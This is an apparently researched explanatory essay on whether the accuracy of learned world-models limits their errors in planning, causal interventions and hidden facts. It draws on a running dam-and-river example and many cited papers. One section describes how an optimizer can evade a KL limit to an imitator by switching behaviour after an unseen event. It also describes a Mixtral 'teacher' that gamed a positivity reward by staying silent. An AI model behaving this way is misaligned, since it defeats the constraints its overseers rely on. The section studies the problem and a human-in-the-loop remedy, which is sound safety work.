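A joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) is a world-model that compresses each observation into a list of numbers and predicts the next list rather than the next observation. This lets it ignore details such as the movement of leaves in a video. A planner then looks for actions whose predicted list matches the goal's list.

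Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalization Theory for JEPA-Based World Models*, bound the loss from such planning. For one step, the expected loss in the probability of reaching the goal is at most

2c√R,

where R is the model's prediction risk for the action it predicts worst. The constant c is the average square root of a density ratio, which compares how common the goal is after an action with how common the starting point is in the data. If c is 1, an R of 0.01 limits the loss to 0.2.

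So this bound also depends on coverage. A low average risk is not enough, because the planner might choose the action that the model predicts worst. If the data contain no examples of an action, the model's risk on that action could have any value.

For plans of T steps, the bound grows in proportion to T, and c becomes the worst case instead of an average. The theorem also assumes that each action has only one possible outcome in each situation, so it doesn't apply to most rivers. With ten steps and an R of 0.0001, the bound is 0.2 if c is 1. If the largest density ratio is 100, then c is 10 and the bound is 2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

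Cui and colleagues also give a version for models trained on finite data. Longer lists of numbers keep more information but are harder to learn, so the bound is tightest at an intermediate length. The bound also contains a constant that does not depend on the amount of data, so more data alone need not bring the guaranteed loss to zero.

### Accepting a plan only when its advantage exceeds the error

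Whether a prediction error matters depends on the comparison the model has to make. In *Dual-Frontier*'s example of two actions that succeed with probabilities of 50% and 49%, a tiny error reverses their order. The paper also constructs the opposite case, in which the model always gets one detail of the next state wrong. Its TV from the truth is therefore 1, the maximum, but the detail has no effect on the reward and the model values every plan correctly.

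The paper therefore judges one proposal at a time, by comparing it with a reference such as current practice. A program accepts the proposal only if

predicted advantage − limit on model error − limit on estimation error > 0.

The limit on model error has to cover both the proposal and the reference. Suppose the reference is current practice, which is worth 2, and the proposal is worth 0, but the model predicts 1 for both. The model is off by 1 on each, but switching to the proposal loses 2. The estimation error arises because the program usually calculates the predicted advantage from a finite number of rollouts.

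One can set the limit on model error by ranking the errors in earlier comparisons whose true results are known, as in conformal prediction. If this limit fails with probability at most 4% and the limit on estimation error fails with probability at most 1%, the chance that the program accepts a proposal that brings no improvement is at most 5%. That chance is averaged over all proposals, so if the program accepts only a tenth of them, up to half of the accepted ones could be useless or harmful. The guarantee also requires new proposals to resemble the earlier ones, and they may not if an optimizer searches for proposals that pass the test.

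A stricter method avoids this by testing every action in every situation. The resulting limits hold for all proposals at once, however they were chosen. For a world with 16 situations and four actions, the paper's formula requires about 98,000 trials of each combination to determine its outcome probabilities to within a TV of 0.01 with 95% confidence. The total is 6.3 million trials, which would be impossible to run on a river. Reusing trials across decisions can greatly reduce the number needed. In one of the paper's tests, 664 trials were enough for 200 successive decisions, compared with 350,400 if each decision had needed its own trials.

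The paper proves that the number of trials any method needs to confirm an advantage must grow with the inverse square of that advantage. If the reward is at most 1 and the chance of error is 5% either way, distinguishing a gain of 0.01 from a loss of 0.01 takes at least about 1,660 trials.

In small simulated worlds, the acceptance rule reduced harmful decisions from 5.1% to 0.3% of 11,520 requests. The paper also tested the rule on language models that call software tools. Each language model first chose an action, and a separate world-model then suggested a revision and predicted its consequences. The table gives the average success rate of one model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on three benchmarks.

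| Rule for accepting revisions | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Never accept | 63.5% |
| Always accept | 50.8% |
| Accept if the predicted advantage is positive | 84.6% |
| Also subtract the estimation error | 87.3% |
| Subtract the model error instead | 90.6% |
| Subtract both | 91.6% |

Always trusting the world-model was worse than ignoring it. Comparing the two actions alone produced most of the improvement, and the error limits added another seven points. These limits were calibrated on earlier requests, so the results support the rule as a practical method but do not test the stricter guarantee.

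### Staying close to an imitator

Designers can also restrain an optimizer by keeping its behavior close to that of people they trust. Developers of language models do something similar in reinforcement learning. They start with a base model that imitates human text and penalize the trained model for its KL divergence from the base model.

If the base model gives an outcome a probability q, making that outcome certain requires a KL divergence of at least ln(1/q) nats from the base model. A limit of 10 nats therefore lets an optimizer make certain something that the base model would do once in 22,026 times. If the base model were a perfect copy of a trusted person who never opens the dam, any finite limit would rule out opening it.

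Suppose a learned imitator gives a probability of 0.1% to opening the dam, which the trusted person would never do. The imitator's excess loss in predicting the person is only 0.001 nats. An optimizer that opens the dam for certain can have a divergence of only 6.9 nats from the imitator, but its divergence from the person is infinite. Training makes the divergence from the person to the imitator small, but this does not limit the divergence from the optimizer to the person.

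Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that more training data may not solve this. Their imitator predicts human actions with the universal Bayesian mixture. For every program that describes the human, the mixture also contains one that makes the same predictions until some event occurs and then switches to earning nearly the maximum reward. Describing the switch takes extra bits for the event, the reward and a search for good actions. If the event has never happened, no data can distinguish the two programs, so the switching program keeps its share of the weight. The earlier example of a run of zeros followed by ones had the same structure.

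An optimizer can wait for the event and then behave like the switching program. If the switch takes 100 extra bits to specify, this adds at most 69 nats of divergence over the optimizer's lifetime. Over a million actions, that averages less than 0.0001 nats per action, so a limit on the average divergence per action would hardly restrict the optimizer. More data help only by leaving fewer simple events that have yet to happen, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the simplest remaining event becomes more complex extremely slowly.

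Limiting total variation (TV) distance instead would be worse, even with a perfect imitator. A TV limit of 0.01 lets the optimizer give a 1% probability to an action the trusted person would never take.

The theorem concerns an imitator that nobody can compute, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment with the language model Mixtral. Mixtral played a student, and an optimizer based on the same model played a teacher who earned rewards when the student's replies sounded positive. With a limit of 20 nats per conversation, the teacher learned to say nothing, because the student then said nothing too, and an empty reply earned half the maximum reward. The teacher used most of its 20 nats early on, and staying silent after that used almost none. With a limit of 10 nats, it did this only part of the time. Another language model judged the 20-nat teacher better than the base model in only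 11% of comparisons.

Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps saying nothing. If they are right, the 10-nat teacher was further from human behavior than its limit suggests. The experiment supports the claim that an optimizer can exploit simple behavior that an imitator considers improbable. It does not show that the highest-reward behavior is generally simple, which must also be true for the theorem to be worrying, and the result was bad teaching rather than a catastrophe.

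Their proposed remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which keeps every model of the human that still has enough posterior weight and assigns each action the lowest probability that any of those models assigns it. Suppose three models assign opening the dam probabilities of 20%, 1% and 0%. The imitator then opens the dam with probability 0% and keeps it shut with probability 80%. With the remaining 20% probability, it asks a human for help.

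The imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the human would, provided the true description of the human is among the models it keeps. An optimizer within 10 nats of the imitator is then also within 10 nats of the human, and it can never do anything the human would never do. For this guarantee to hold with 95% probability, the threshold for keeping a model must be less than a twentieth of the true description's prior weight. If that description takes 1,000 bits, the threshold is below 2^(-1004), so the imitator may have to keep models with almost no weight.

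The imitator may therefore ask for help very often at first. An earlier theorem that Cohen and colleagues cite limits this by showing that the cubes of the imitator's probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time. A probability of 1/√t at step t would satisfy this condition and lead to about 200 requests in the first 10,000 steps.

Nobody knows how to compute a good approximation of this imitator, so nobody has tested the remedy. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a collection of separately trained models might be a start. They hesitate to recommend such a collection where it could lead to catastrophe, unless there is a strong argument that its models cover every important possibility.

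## Does predictive accuracy limit error about interventions and hidden facts?

In the relief-channel example, operators opened the channel on random days. If they had opened it for reasons missing from the records, a model could predict the records perfectly and still be wrong about what opening the channel does. Predictive accuracy would then limit that error very weakly or not at all, and more records of the same kind would not help. A useful bound requires experiments or assumptions about causes. The same problem affects questions about facts that never appear in the records.

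### One set of records, two causal models

Suppose a sluice gate was open on half of the recorded days, and the meadow below it was wet on exactly those days. In one model, water from the open gate wets the meadow. In another, rain wets the meadow and also prompts the gatekeeper to open the gate, whose water flows elsewhere. The records do not mention rain. Both models assign probability 0.5 to "open and wet" and 0.5 to "shut and dry". This matches the true distribution, so both have zero excess loss.

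If the authority opens the gate by hand on a day it picks without regard to the weather, the probability of a wet meadow is 1 in the gate model and 0.5 in the rain model. An answer of 0.75 is off by 0.25 whichever model is right, and any other answer has a larger worst-case error. If the gate was open and the meadow wet on only 1% of days, the two probabilities are 1 and 0.01, and the smallest possible worst-case error is 0.495.

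The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced the notation P(Y | do(X = x)) for the distribution of Y when someone sets X to x. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) defines setting X as removing every influence that normally determines X while leaving the rest of the system unchanged. Ordinary conditioning keeps those influences. If the keeper has opened the gate as usual, both models give a wet meadow probability 1, because in the rain model an open gate is a sign of rain.

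The records do rule out some answers. On days when the keeper opened the gate anyway, opening it by hand would have changed nothing. On the other days, the meadow might have become wet or not. So

P(open and wet) ≤ P(wet | do(open)) ≤ P(open and wet) + P(shut).

In the example, this gives a range from 0.5 to 1, with the two models at its ends. If the authority calculates the range from a learned model instead of P, each end is off by at most the TV distance, which is at most √(ε/2). An ε of 0.02 can widen the range by up to 0.1 at each end. Perfect accuracy would remove this error, but the range would still be as wide as the fraction of days when the gate was shut. That width is 0.99 for a channel that operators opened on 1% of days and 1 for the dam, which nobody opened, so the bound for the dam is vacuous.

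### The causal hierarchy theorem

*On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) divides questions into three layers: what one variable indicates about another, what happens if someone sets a variable, and what would have happened in a particular case if things had been different. In an invented medical example, the first two layers give opposite answers about a drug. The survival rate is 43 percentage points higher among patients who take the drug than among those who do not. But if doctors gave it to everyone, 25% would survive, compared with 40% if they gave it to no one. The doctors had been giving it mainly to patients whom it helped. A model with zero excess loss would reproduce the 43-point difference exactly, and a health official who mistook that difference for the drug's effect and gave everyone the drug would cause deaths.

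Their causal hierarchy theorem shows that this gap between layers is normal. It covers structural causal models, which are lists of mechanisms that each compute one variable from other variables and hidden random inputs. For a model drawn at random from any smooth distribution, the probability that its lower-layer facts determine all its higher-layer facts is zero.

For the step from observation to intervention, "almost never" becomes "never", because for every causal model there is another that gives the same observations but different effects. If some variables are correlated, a hidden common cause can produce the correlation, as rain does for the gate and the meadow. If no variables are correlated, interventions can still have effects. Bareinboim and colleagues describe a treatment that half of the patients receive, where half of the treated and half of the untreated recover. The treatment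 may do nothing. Or a quarter of all patients may be people who would recover only with the treatment and never get it, in which case treating everyone would raise the recovery rate from 50% to 75%.

A randomized trial would distinguish these two cases, but even a perfect trial leaves some questions in the third layer unanswered. Suppose half of the patients die in both the treated and untreated groups of a trial, and we ask whether one treated patient who died would have lived without the treatment. In one model that fits the trial, the treatment has no effect on anyone, so this patient would have died anyway. In another, the treatment saves everyone who would have died without it and kills everyone who would have recovered, so this patient would have lived.

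### Experiments and assumptions that restore a bound

The most direct remedy is to experiment. If the authority chooses the days to open the gate by coin toss, the weather cannot influence the choice. Over five such days, the rain model gives only a 3% chance that the meadow is wet every time. With 100 independent openings, Hoeffding's inequality bounds the error in the measured probability at 0.12, as it did for 100 held-out floods.

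The authority can do without an experiment if the records contain every common cause of the gate's position and the state of the meadow. Suppose rain is the only one and the authority starts recording it. The effect of opening the gate is then an average over weather z:

P(wet | do(open)) = Σ P(z) × P(wet | open, z).

The right-hand side contains only ordinary predictions, so a bound on prediction error also gives a bound for the intervention, though a looser one. If the keeper opens the gate on 90% of rainy days and 2% of dry days, openings in dry weather are 50 times rarer in the records than they would be if the gate were always open. The average excess loss for the meadow under hand opening is therefore at most 50ε. With an ε of 0.0002, that is 0.01 nats, and the average TV is at most 0.07. In the original example the keeper never opened the gate in dry weather, so even recording rain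 would not have given a finite bound.

The bound also fails if there is another common cause that nobody recorded. Neither the model's accuracy nor its description length is evidence against such a cause. The assumption that there is none has to come from knowledge of how the gate works. Researchers often express it as a causal graph, with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. With some graphs, they can calculate an intervention's effect even when a common cause is hidden. This matters when they can't run an experiment. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* gives the example of stress during pregnancy, which no researcher could ethically induce.

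### Facts that never appear in the data

A similar argument applies to a hidden fact. Suppose the river is high on 30% of days, independently from day to day, and the authority wants to know when the soil is saturated, which nobody has recorded. In one model, the soil is saturated on 30% of days, and the river is high on exactly those days. In another, the soil is saturated on 60% of days, and the river is high on half of those days and no others. Both models correctly predict a 30% chance of a high river each day. But when the river is low, the probability that the soil is saturated is zero in the first model and about 43% in the second.

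Excess loss measures only how well a model predicts what the records contain. Its claims about the soil affect its loss only through its predictions for the river, so two accounts of the soil that lead to the same river predictions have the same loss. To choose between them, the authority could dig up soil on some days when the river is low, or learn from a soil scientist how often saturated soil produces a high river.

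Hospital records have this problem on a large scale. *The Dark Matter of Clinical Data* (2026) models a patient's outcome as depending on the hospital and on a hidden physiological state. The hospital also affects what the records show about that state. The paper proves that the records do not determine whether the outcome depends on physiology in the same way at every hospital. For example, if 20% of patients die at one hospital and 10% at another, the first hospital could have sicker patients or worse care. A program that predicted every hospital's death rate exactly might still give bad advice about where to send a patient.

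### Taxi routes through Manhattan

These arguments show that an accurate predictor can have the wrong structure, but they don't show how often trained models do. Researchers can test this in artificial worlds whose structure they know.

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on turn-by-turn directions for routes in Manhattan. The map has 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way street segments. They trained separate models on shortest paths, on shortest paths computed with randomly altered street lengths, and on random walks. Each model received a starting point and a destination and predicted one turn at a time.

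The models' most probable next turn was legal nearly 100% of the time. The researchers then forced detours by sometimes replacing a model's turn with a random legal one. The table shows how often the whole route was still valid. Its last column comes from a later study of the same models.

| Training routes | No detours | 1% of turns replaced | 10% replaced | 75% replaced | Intersections readable inside the model |
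|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 13% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% | 17% |
| Random walks | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% | 99.6% |

The shortest-path training sequences average about 40 tokens, so replacing 1% of turns would affect at most about a third of routes of that length. Most of the affected routes must have failed. Shortest paths contain very few of the situations that follow a wrong turn, while random walks contain many. This fits the theory of coverage, since the three models were almost equally accurate on the kind of data each was trained on.

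Legal turns are also a weak test of whether a model has learned the map. Vafa and colleagues prove that a model has recovered the rules of such a world if it allows exactly the legal moves after every possible sequence. But a model can be nearly right about legal moves and still know very little about the world. In their example, two players drop disks into seven columns with room for 1,000 disks each. A program that always gives every column a probability of one in seven contains no information about the board, yet its next move is legal in more than 99% of positions.

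Their own test checks whether a model allows the same continuations after two different routes that reach the same place on the way to the same destination. The random-walk model passed half the time, and the shortest-path model 10% of the time. When the researchers drew the map implied by the random-walk model's routes, it had streets running in impossible directions and passing over one another.

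Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the random-walk model's internal activity and reached a different conclusion. For 99.6% of intersections, they could detect the taxi's presence from this activity at least 90% of the time. When they edited the activity to place the taxi at a neighboring intersection, the model usually chose the turn that would be right from there. So the model contained a good map and used it to choose turns. The illegal turns came mostly from errors in tracking the taxi's position late in long rides that were still far from their destination. Such situations made up 0.1% of the training distribution but 5.4% of a test with distant destinations. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the position signal, the share of rides in that test with no illegal turns rose from 91.5% to 97.3%.

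The shortest-path models also had much worse internal maps, as the last column of the table shows. The figures depend on the method. With a different probe, Vafa and colleagues correctly recovered the current intersection 91% of the time even in the shortest-path model. But models that made legal turns at nearly the same rate clearly differed in how much of the map they contained, and a fairly complete map did not prevent errors in unfamiliar situations.

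Vafa and colleagues also gave seating-arrangement puzzles to 2024 language models. GPT-4 solved every puzzle, but scored only 0.21 out of 1 on a measure of whether it accepted the same further statements after equivalent sets of clues. This is weak evidence about current models. In Potash's 2026 test of probability judgments, the best frontier models gave nearly consistent answers, but the problems were different, and consistent answers don't show that a model has the right causal structure.

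### Orbits and the force law

Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Isaac Newton later explained them by a force that weakens with the square of the distance. Both accounts predict nearly the same positions. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a transformer with 109 million parameters would learn forces from orbits. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions of the planets' positions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect.

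They then trained it further to predict the force on each planet and searched for the formula that best fit its predictions. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. For five different samples of solar systems, the search returned five different nonsensical formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which does not depend on distance. When the researchers instead gave a program the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure found Newton's law.

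Part of this failure may have been unavoidable. A planet's path around a much heavier sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, but the force on it is proportional to that mass. The mass is therefore close to a hidden fact, and accurate orbits help little in finding it. The difficulty of finding the mass cannot explain why some of the formulas left out distance, which the model could have computed from the positions.

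The same paper suggests another reason, based on experiments with the board game Othello. When the researchers trained a model of Othello moves to output the board, the board it produced was often wrong but still allowed the right set of legal moves. Training a model to predict the next move does little to make it distinguish between boards that allow the same moves.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, a reply to the orbit result, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found that details of the setup mattered a great deal. The original model received each coordinate as one of 7,000 unrelated symbols, so it had to learn from data that neighboring symbols meant neighboring positions, and did so only roughly. Liu and colleagues used ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training to keep errors from building up. Their transformer fitted ellipses when given a long history of positions, but developed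 an internal representation of the force when restricted to the most recent ones.

Their test was simpler, with a single planet and the same sun every time, but one prediction task still clearly led to two structures. The difference would matter under an intervention, such as a rocket pushing the planet onto a new orbit. A program that calculates forces from the last two positions could soon predict the new path, while one that fits a single ellipse to the whole history would mix positions from both orbits.

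### What a capable agent must have learned

Some theorems guarantee that a system contains an accurate model, but they assume success at acting rather than accuracy at predicting. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, notes that their result covers interventions but not counterfactuals, and that it assumes the agent is deterministic and has a bounded worst-case loss.

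A simple bet shows why an agent's choices reveal causal probabilities if it adapts well to interventions. The agent learns that someone will open the sluice gate by hand tomorrow, and it can buy a ticket that pays 1 if the meadow is wet. At a price of 0.75, buying is right if the gate wets the meadow and wrong if rain does. Let p be the true value of P(wet | do(open)). If the agent's expected loss relative to the best choice is never more than r, it must buy at any price below p − r and refuse at any price above p + r. The price at which it switches from buying to refusing is therefore within r of p.

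Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, extended the idea from changing environments to changing goals. A goal here can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between such sequences. They assume that for every such goal, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − f times the best possible. They also assume that the agent observes the full state of the environment, that there are finitely many states, that the rules do not change, and that every state can lead back to every other. Let p be the true probability that a given action in a given state leads to some next state. A program that only observes the agent's choices can then estimate p with

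error ≤ √(2p(1 − p)/((n − 1)(1 − f))).

The estimates come from either-or goals. In Nayebi's version, the agent must bet in advance either that at most k of n attempts at the action will lead to the given state or that more than k will. If p is 0.3 and n is 100, a good agent bets on "more" when k is 20 and on "at most" when k is 40. The value of k at which it switches, divided by n, is roughly p.

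With a failure rate f of 10% and p = 0.5, the error is at most 0.075 when n = 101 and 0.024 when n = 1,001. The limit is again less informative for rare outcomes. If p = 0.001 and n = 1,001, the error is at most 0.0015, so the estimate could be zero or more than twice the true value.

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a random world with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee for any of them. The average error of the extracted model still fell in proportion to 1/√n, with n redefined as the longest goal length at which the agent's average loss stayed low.

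The theorem does not apply to agents that plan only one step ahead. Such an agent mostly has to rank its actions, and the ranking is the same whether they succeed with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that the choices of an agent that is optimal for immediate goals give no information about the size of these probabilities.

Even a perfect model of the results of each action leaves some causal questions open. If a state consists of two variables that change together, such as the levels at two gauges, the model may not determine which affects the other. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in a fixed one.

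### Average performance and hidden states

Nayebi replaces the worst-case assumption with a limit on the average loss, and allows agents that act partly at random. Let r be the agent's average shortfall on the either-or goals, as a fraction of the best possible chance of success. The average error of the extracted probabilities is then at most

t/√n + r/c, plus a term of order 1/n,

where c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ), t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)), and γ is any number between 0 and 0.5. With a γ of 0.25, an n of 10,000 and an r of 0.01, the two main terms add up to 0.032.

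A bound of 0.032 on the average error can be weak, because the average covers every possible transition, and most of these have a probability near zero. In a world with 20 states, the probabilities of the next state average 1/20, so a model that gives every transition a probability of zero has an average error of only 0.05. With 1,000 states, its average error is 0.001, far below the bound. Longer goals do not solve this, because r/c is always larger than r. The bound is lower than this model's error only if the agent's average shortfall is less than one divided by the number of states.

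Nayebi shows that when part of the state is hidden, success no longer guarantees that anyone can recover the underlying rules, because different hidden rules can lead to the same observations. Success does require the agent's memory to separate histories that call for clearly different predictions, but only when the goals test those predictions.

These theorems do not contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, because success at reaching goals in the real world is evidence from interventions. An agent that had managed the river well through many dam openings would have to contain a good model of their effects. The authority has no such agent, and an agent's success inside the authority's river model would not be evidence about the real river. The theorems also assume that every state can be reached from every other, which excludes permanent losses such as the destruction of the town.

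### Recovering hidden variables under strong assumptions

*When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that training on observations alone can recover hidden variables if the world has the right form. LeJEPA is a method for training JEPAs, which turn each observation into a list of numbers. Training makes the lists for related observations, such as successive video frames, more similar while keeping the numbers spread out in a standard Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution.

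In the theorem, the world has N hidden variables, which form a vector z. They are independent, each has a standard Gaussian distribution, and from one observation to the next they change according to

z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) × noise,

where ρ is between 0 and 1. An unknown function turns z into what the model observes. Let h be the list of numbers that the model produces. The average squared distance between successive values of h is at least 2(1 − ρ)N, and it reaches this minimum only if h is a rotation or reflection of z.

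This is because distortions are harder to predict. If ρ is 0.9, a hidden variable has a correlation of 0.9 with its next value. The correlation falls to 0.9², or 0.81, for the part of h that depends on the square of the variable, and to 0.9³, or about 0.73, for the part that depends on the cube. Any nonlinear part therefore increases the distance.

They also prove a version for imperfect training. Let a be the amount by which the loss exceeds its minimum, and let w measure how far the covariances of the numbers in h are from their target. Then for some rotation or reflection of z, the average squared error of h is at most

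D + (w + D)², where D = a/(2ρ(1 − ρ)).

When each hidden variable has a variance of 1, and ρ = 0.9, a = 0.01 and w = 0.05, the bound is 0.067. This is an error bound for hidden variables based on a training loss, and the soil example seemed to rule out a result of this kind.

As with the unknown entropy, this bound is hard to use in practice because the minimum loss depends on ρ, which describes unobserved variables. Suppose training with one hidden variable ends at a loss of 0.25. We cannot tell from the loss alone whether this is the minimum. If ρ is 0.875, it is, and the recovery is perfect. If ρ is 0.9, the minimum is 0.2, so a is 0.05 and the bound is at least 0.28.

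Because of the rotation, if the hidden variables are snowmelt and soil moisture, each of the model's numbers may be a mixture of the two. Klindt and colleagues prove that the best plan stays the same when plans are scored by something rotations don't change, such as the distance to a goal. But to find out how much snow is melting, someone would have to measure it on a few days and use those measurements to work out the mixture.

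The paper proves that, among worlds with independent variables, a stable distribution and additive noise, only Gaussian ones have this guarantee. In a test with images of a simulated two-jointed robot arm, the model recovered the joint angles with an R² of up to 0.95 when the researchers drew the angles from a Gaussian process, but the overall R² never exceeded 0.5 when the movements came from a robot pursuing goals. As with the taxi routes, data from purposeful behavior gave a worse model than data from random movement. Klindt and colleagues acknowledge that observations alone cannot show whether the real world's hidden variables are Gaussian. They also leave open how to learn the effects of actions on the recovered variables.

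## Does simplicity justify trust where there are no data?

When two models predict the gauge records equally well but disagree about the dam, many people would trust the simpler one. Philosophers call this preference Occam's razor. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simplicity in the Philosophy of Science* lists several meanings of "simpler", including fewer entities or causes, fewer adjustable parameters, fewer extra assumptions and a more unified explanation.

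The Occam bound, a theorem, shows that a model with a short description is unlikely to fit many records by luck, so its accuracy on them is a good guide to its accuracy on similar days. To trust a simple model about the dam, the authority would need a different claim, that simpler models are more likely to be true, and no theorem supports that claim.

### A bound that rewards early commitment

The proof of the Occam bound works for any code that someone fixes before seeing the records, including one that favors complicated models. Suppose a hydrologist has a favorite river model that takes 16,000 bits to write down. Before seeing the records, the hydrologist shortens its description to "1" and puts a 0 in front of every other model's description. With 100,000 records, the bound on the gap between the favorite's training error and its true error falls from 0.24 to 0.0043, although the model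 is no simpler. A model that used to take 1,000 bits now takes 1,001, which hardly changes its bound.

Tom Sterkenburg (2023), in *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor*, traces this point to Judea Pearl, who wrote in 1978 that simplicity's role in such results was "only incidental". Any equally small set of models would have given the same guarantee. Daniel Herrmann later made the same point with an "Anti-Occam algorithm", which chooses from small sets of complicated models and has a parallel guarantee.

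No code can favor all complicated models, because there are too many of them. The weights add up to at most 1, so only finitely many models can have a weight above any given level, though whoever fixes the code can choose which ones. The bound also does not imply that any of them is accurate. If the hydrologist's favorite is wrong on 40% of the records, the bound guarantees only that it is wrong on at most 40.4% of new days.

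### Grue and the choice of language

In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), Nelson Goodman called an object "grue" if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Before that date, every emerald found to be green is also grue. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" fit this evidence equally well, but they disagree about emeralds that nobody examines in time. The second rule seems more complicated because the definition of "grue" mentions a date. But for someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen", which swaps green and blue in that definition, the definition of "green" would have to mention the date.

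The same construction works for the dam example. Say that a river "grises" if it rises while the dam is shut or falls while the dam is open, and that it "gralls" if it falls while the dam is shut or rises while the dam is open. The dam was shut in every record, so the rules "rain makes the river rise" and "rain makes the river grise" both fit all the data. The rule about rising is shorter in English, but the rule about grising is shorter in a language that has only the new words.

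Goodman's answer was to prefer words that people have long used in successful predictions. That favors "rise", but the authority would still need a reason to think English speakers' habits are a guide to what happens when a dam opens.

The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of language can matter. A program written in one general-purpose language can run in another if an interpreter comes first. So for any rule x,

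|K_A(x) − K_B(x)| ≤ c,

where K_A and K_B are the lengths of the shortest descriptions of x in languages A and B, and c is the length of the longer of the two interpreters. The constant c does not depend on x.

But c can be larger than the difference in length between two rules. Suppose each interpreter takes 500 bits. The theorem then allows the rule about rising to take 100 bits in language A and 130 in language B, while the rule about grising takes 120 in A and 110 in B. A prior based on A favors rising by a factor of 2^20, about a million, and a prior based on B favors grising by the same factor. Records from days with the dam shut change neither figure. The theorem guarantees that both languages rank two rules in the same order only if the rules' lengths in one language differ by more than 1,000 bits, the combined length of the interpreters.

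The choice of language matters much less on ordinary days. Adding 500 bits to a 1,000-bit model raises its gap from 0.059 to 0.072, and the effect shrinks as records accumulate. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that for any two fixed languages, the difference in description length per symbol goes to zero as the sequence grows, but if the sequence is fixed first, someone can choose two languages that make the difference as large as they like.

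The philosopher John Norton argues that description length is a guide to truth only if someone has chosen a language in which the truths are short. Hydrologists have done this to some extent, since in their language it takes few words to say that water flowing past a dam must go somewhere. A short description in that language is some reason to trust a model of the dam, but only because the language reflects what hydrologists know about water.

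### No free lunch

In the 1990s, David Wolpert proved the no-free-lunch theorems. He showed that all learning algorithms perform equally well on cases outside their training data when their performance is averaged over all possible worlds.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate this with an algorithm that predicts each morning for three days whether the oatmeal will be tasty, based on the days before. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible algorithms. Each algorithm makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in three and three errors in one, because on any given morning its prediction is correct in half of the histories still possible. Averaged over the eight histories, the error is 50% for every algorithm, including one that always expects the opposite of what happened before.

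Wolpert applies the result to scientific method in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020). Suppose scientist A tests several algorithms on data held out from their training (cross-validation) and chooses the one that does best, while scientist B chooses the one that does worst. According to Wolpert, we have no a priori reason to prefer A's conclusions to B's. How well an algorithm does depends on how well its assumptions match the problems that arise.

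Sterkenburg and Grünwald object to the averaging. Giving every history the same probability makes each day an independent toss of a fair coin. After 1,000 tasty breakfasts, the chance of another would still be 50%. The average therefore assumes that learning is impossible, and nobody has to accept that assumption. They do accept that no algorithm working from data alone can succeed in every world. Many standard algorithms also take as input a set of candidate models, which expresses the user's assumptions. For any such set, theorems can show that cross-validation is better than its opposite, but they cannot show that the set is good.

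The Occam bound is consistent with Wolpert's theorems. If the river's rises and falls were as random as fair coin tosses, with 95% probability every 1,000-bit model would be wrong on at least 44% of the 100,000 training records. So if one of them is wrong on only 10%, the records are strong evidence that ordinary days are not like coin tosses. The records contain no such evidence about days with the dam open, because they are compatible with any pattern of outcomes on those days. Any preference among the patterns must therefore come from something other than the records.

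Preferring simplicity can still be a good strategy in a complicated world. Peter Grünwald sees a strategy as clever or stupid, rather than true or false. Sterkenburg (2026) supports this with an example of 100 nested families of models, with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. One program picks the model with the lowest training error from the largest family. Another adds a penalty that grows with the size of the family. If the 25th family contains the best model, the second program's error bound is about half as large as the first's. If only the largest family contains it, the second program's bound is about 2% larger. The penalty can therefore improve the bound a lot at the risk of worsening it slightly, but the bounds apply only to new cases from the same source as the training data.

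### Akaike's theorem and predictive accuracy

Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober made a related case in a 1994 paper on when simpler theories predict more accurately. They relied on a theorem that the statistician Hirotugu Akaike had published in 1973. For a family of models with k adjustable parameters, fitted to n records,

estimated log loss on new cases = training log loss + k/n, in nats.

The k/n term has two equal parts, both caused by the k parameters fitting noise in the records. Compared with the best possible settings, the fitted parameters lower the training loss by k/(2n) on average and raise the loss on new cases by the same amount.

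Suppose a family of river models with 10 parameters has a training loss of 0.560 nats, and a family with 1,000 parameters has a training loss of 0.552. With 100,000 records, the estimates are 0.5601 and 0.562, so the simpler family should predict better. With a million records and the same training losses, the estimates are 0.5600 and 0.553, so the larger family should predict better.

Forster and Sober concluded that simplicity matters because it helps prediction, whether or not the simpler theory is true. They noted that a simpler theory is often less probable. A straight line is a parabola with no curvature, so "the relation is a straight line" cannot be more probable than "the relation is a parabola of some kind". Yet with few data, the best-fitting line may predict better than the best-fitting parabola, even if the true relation is slightly curved.

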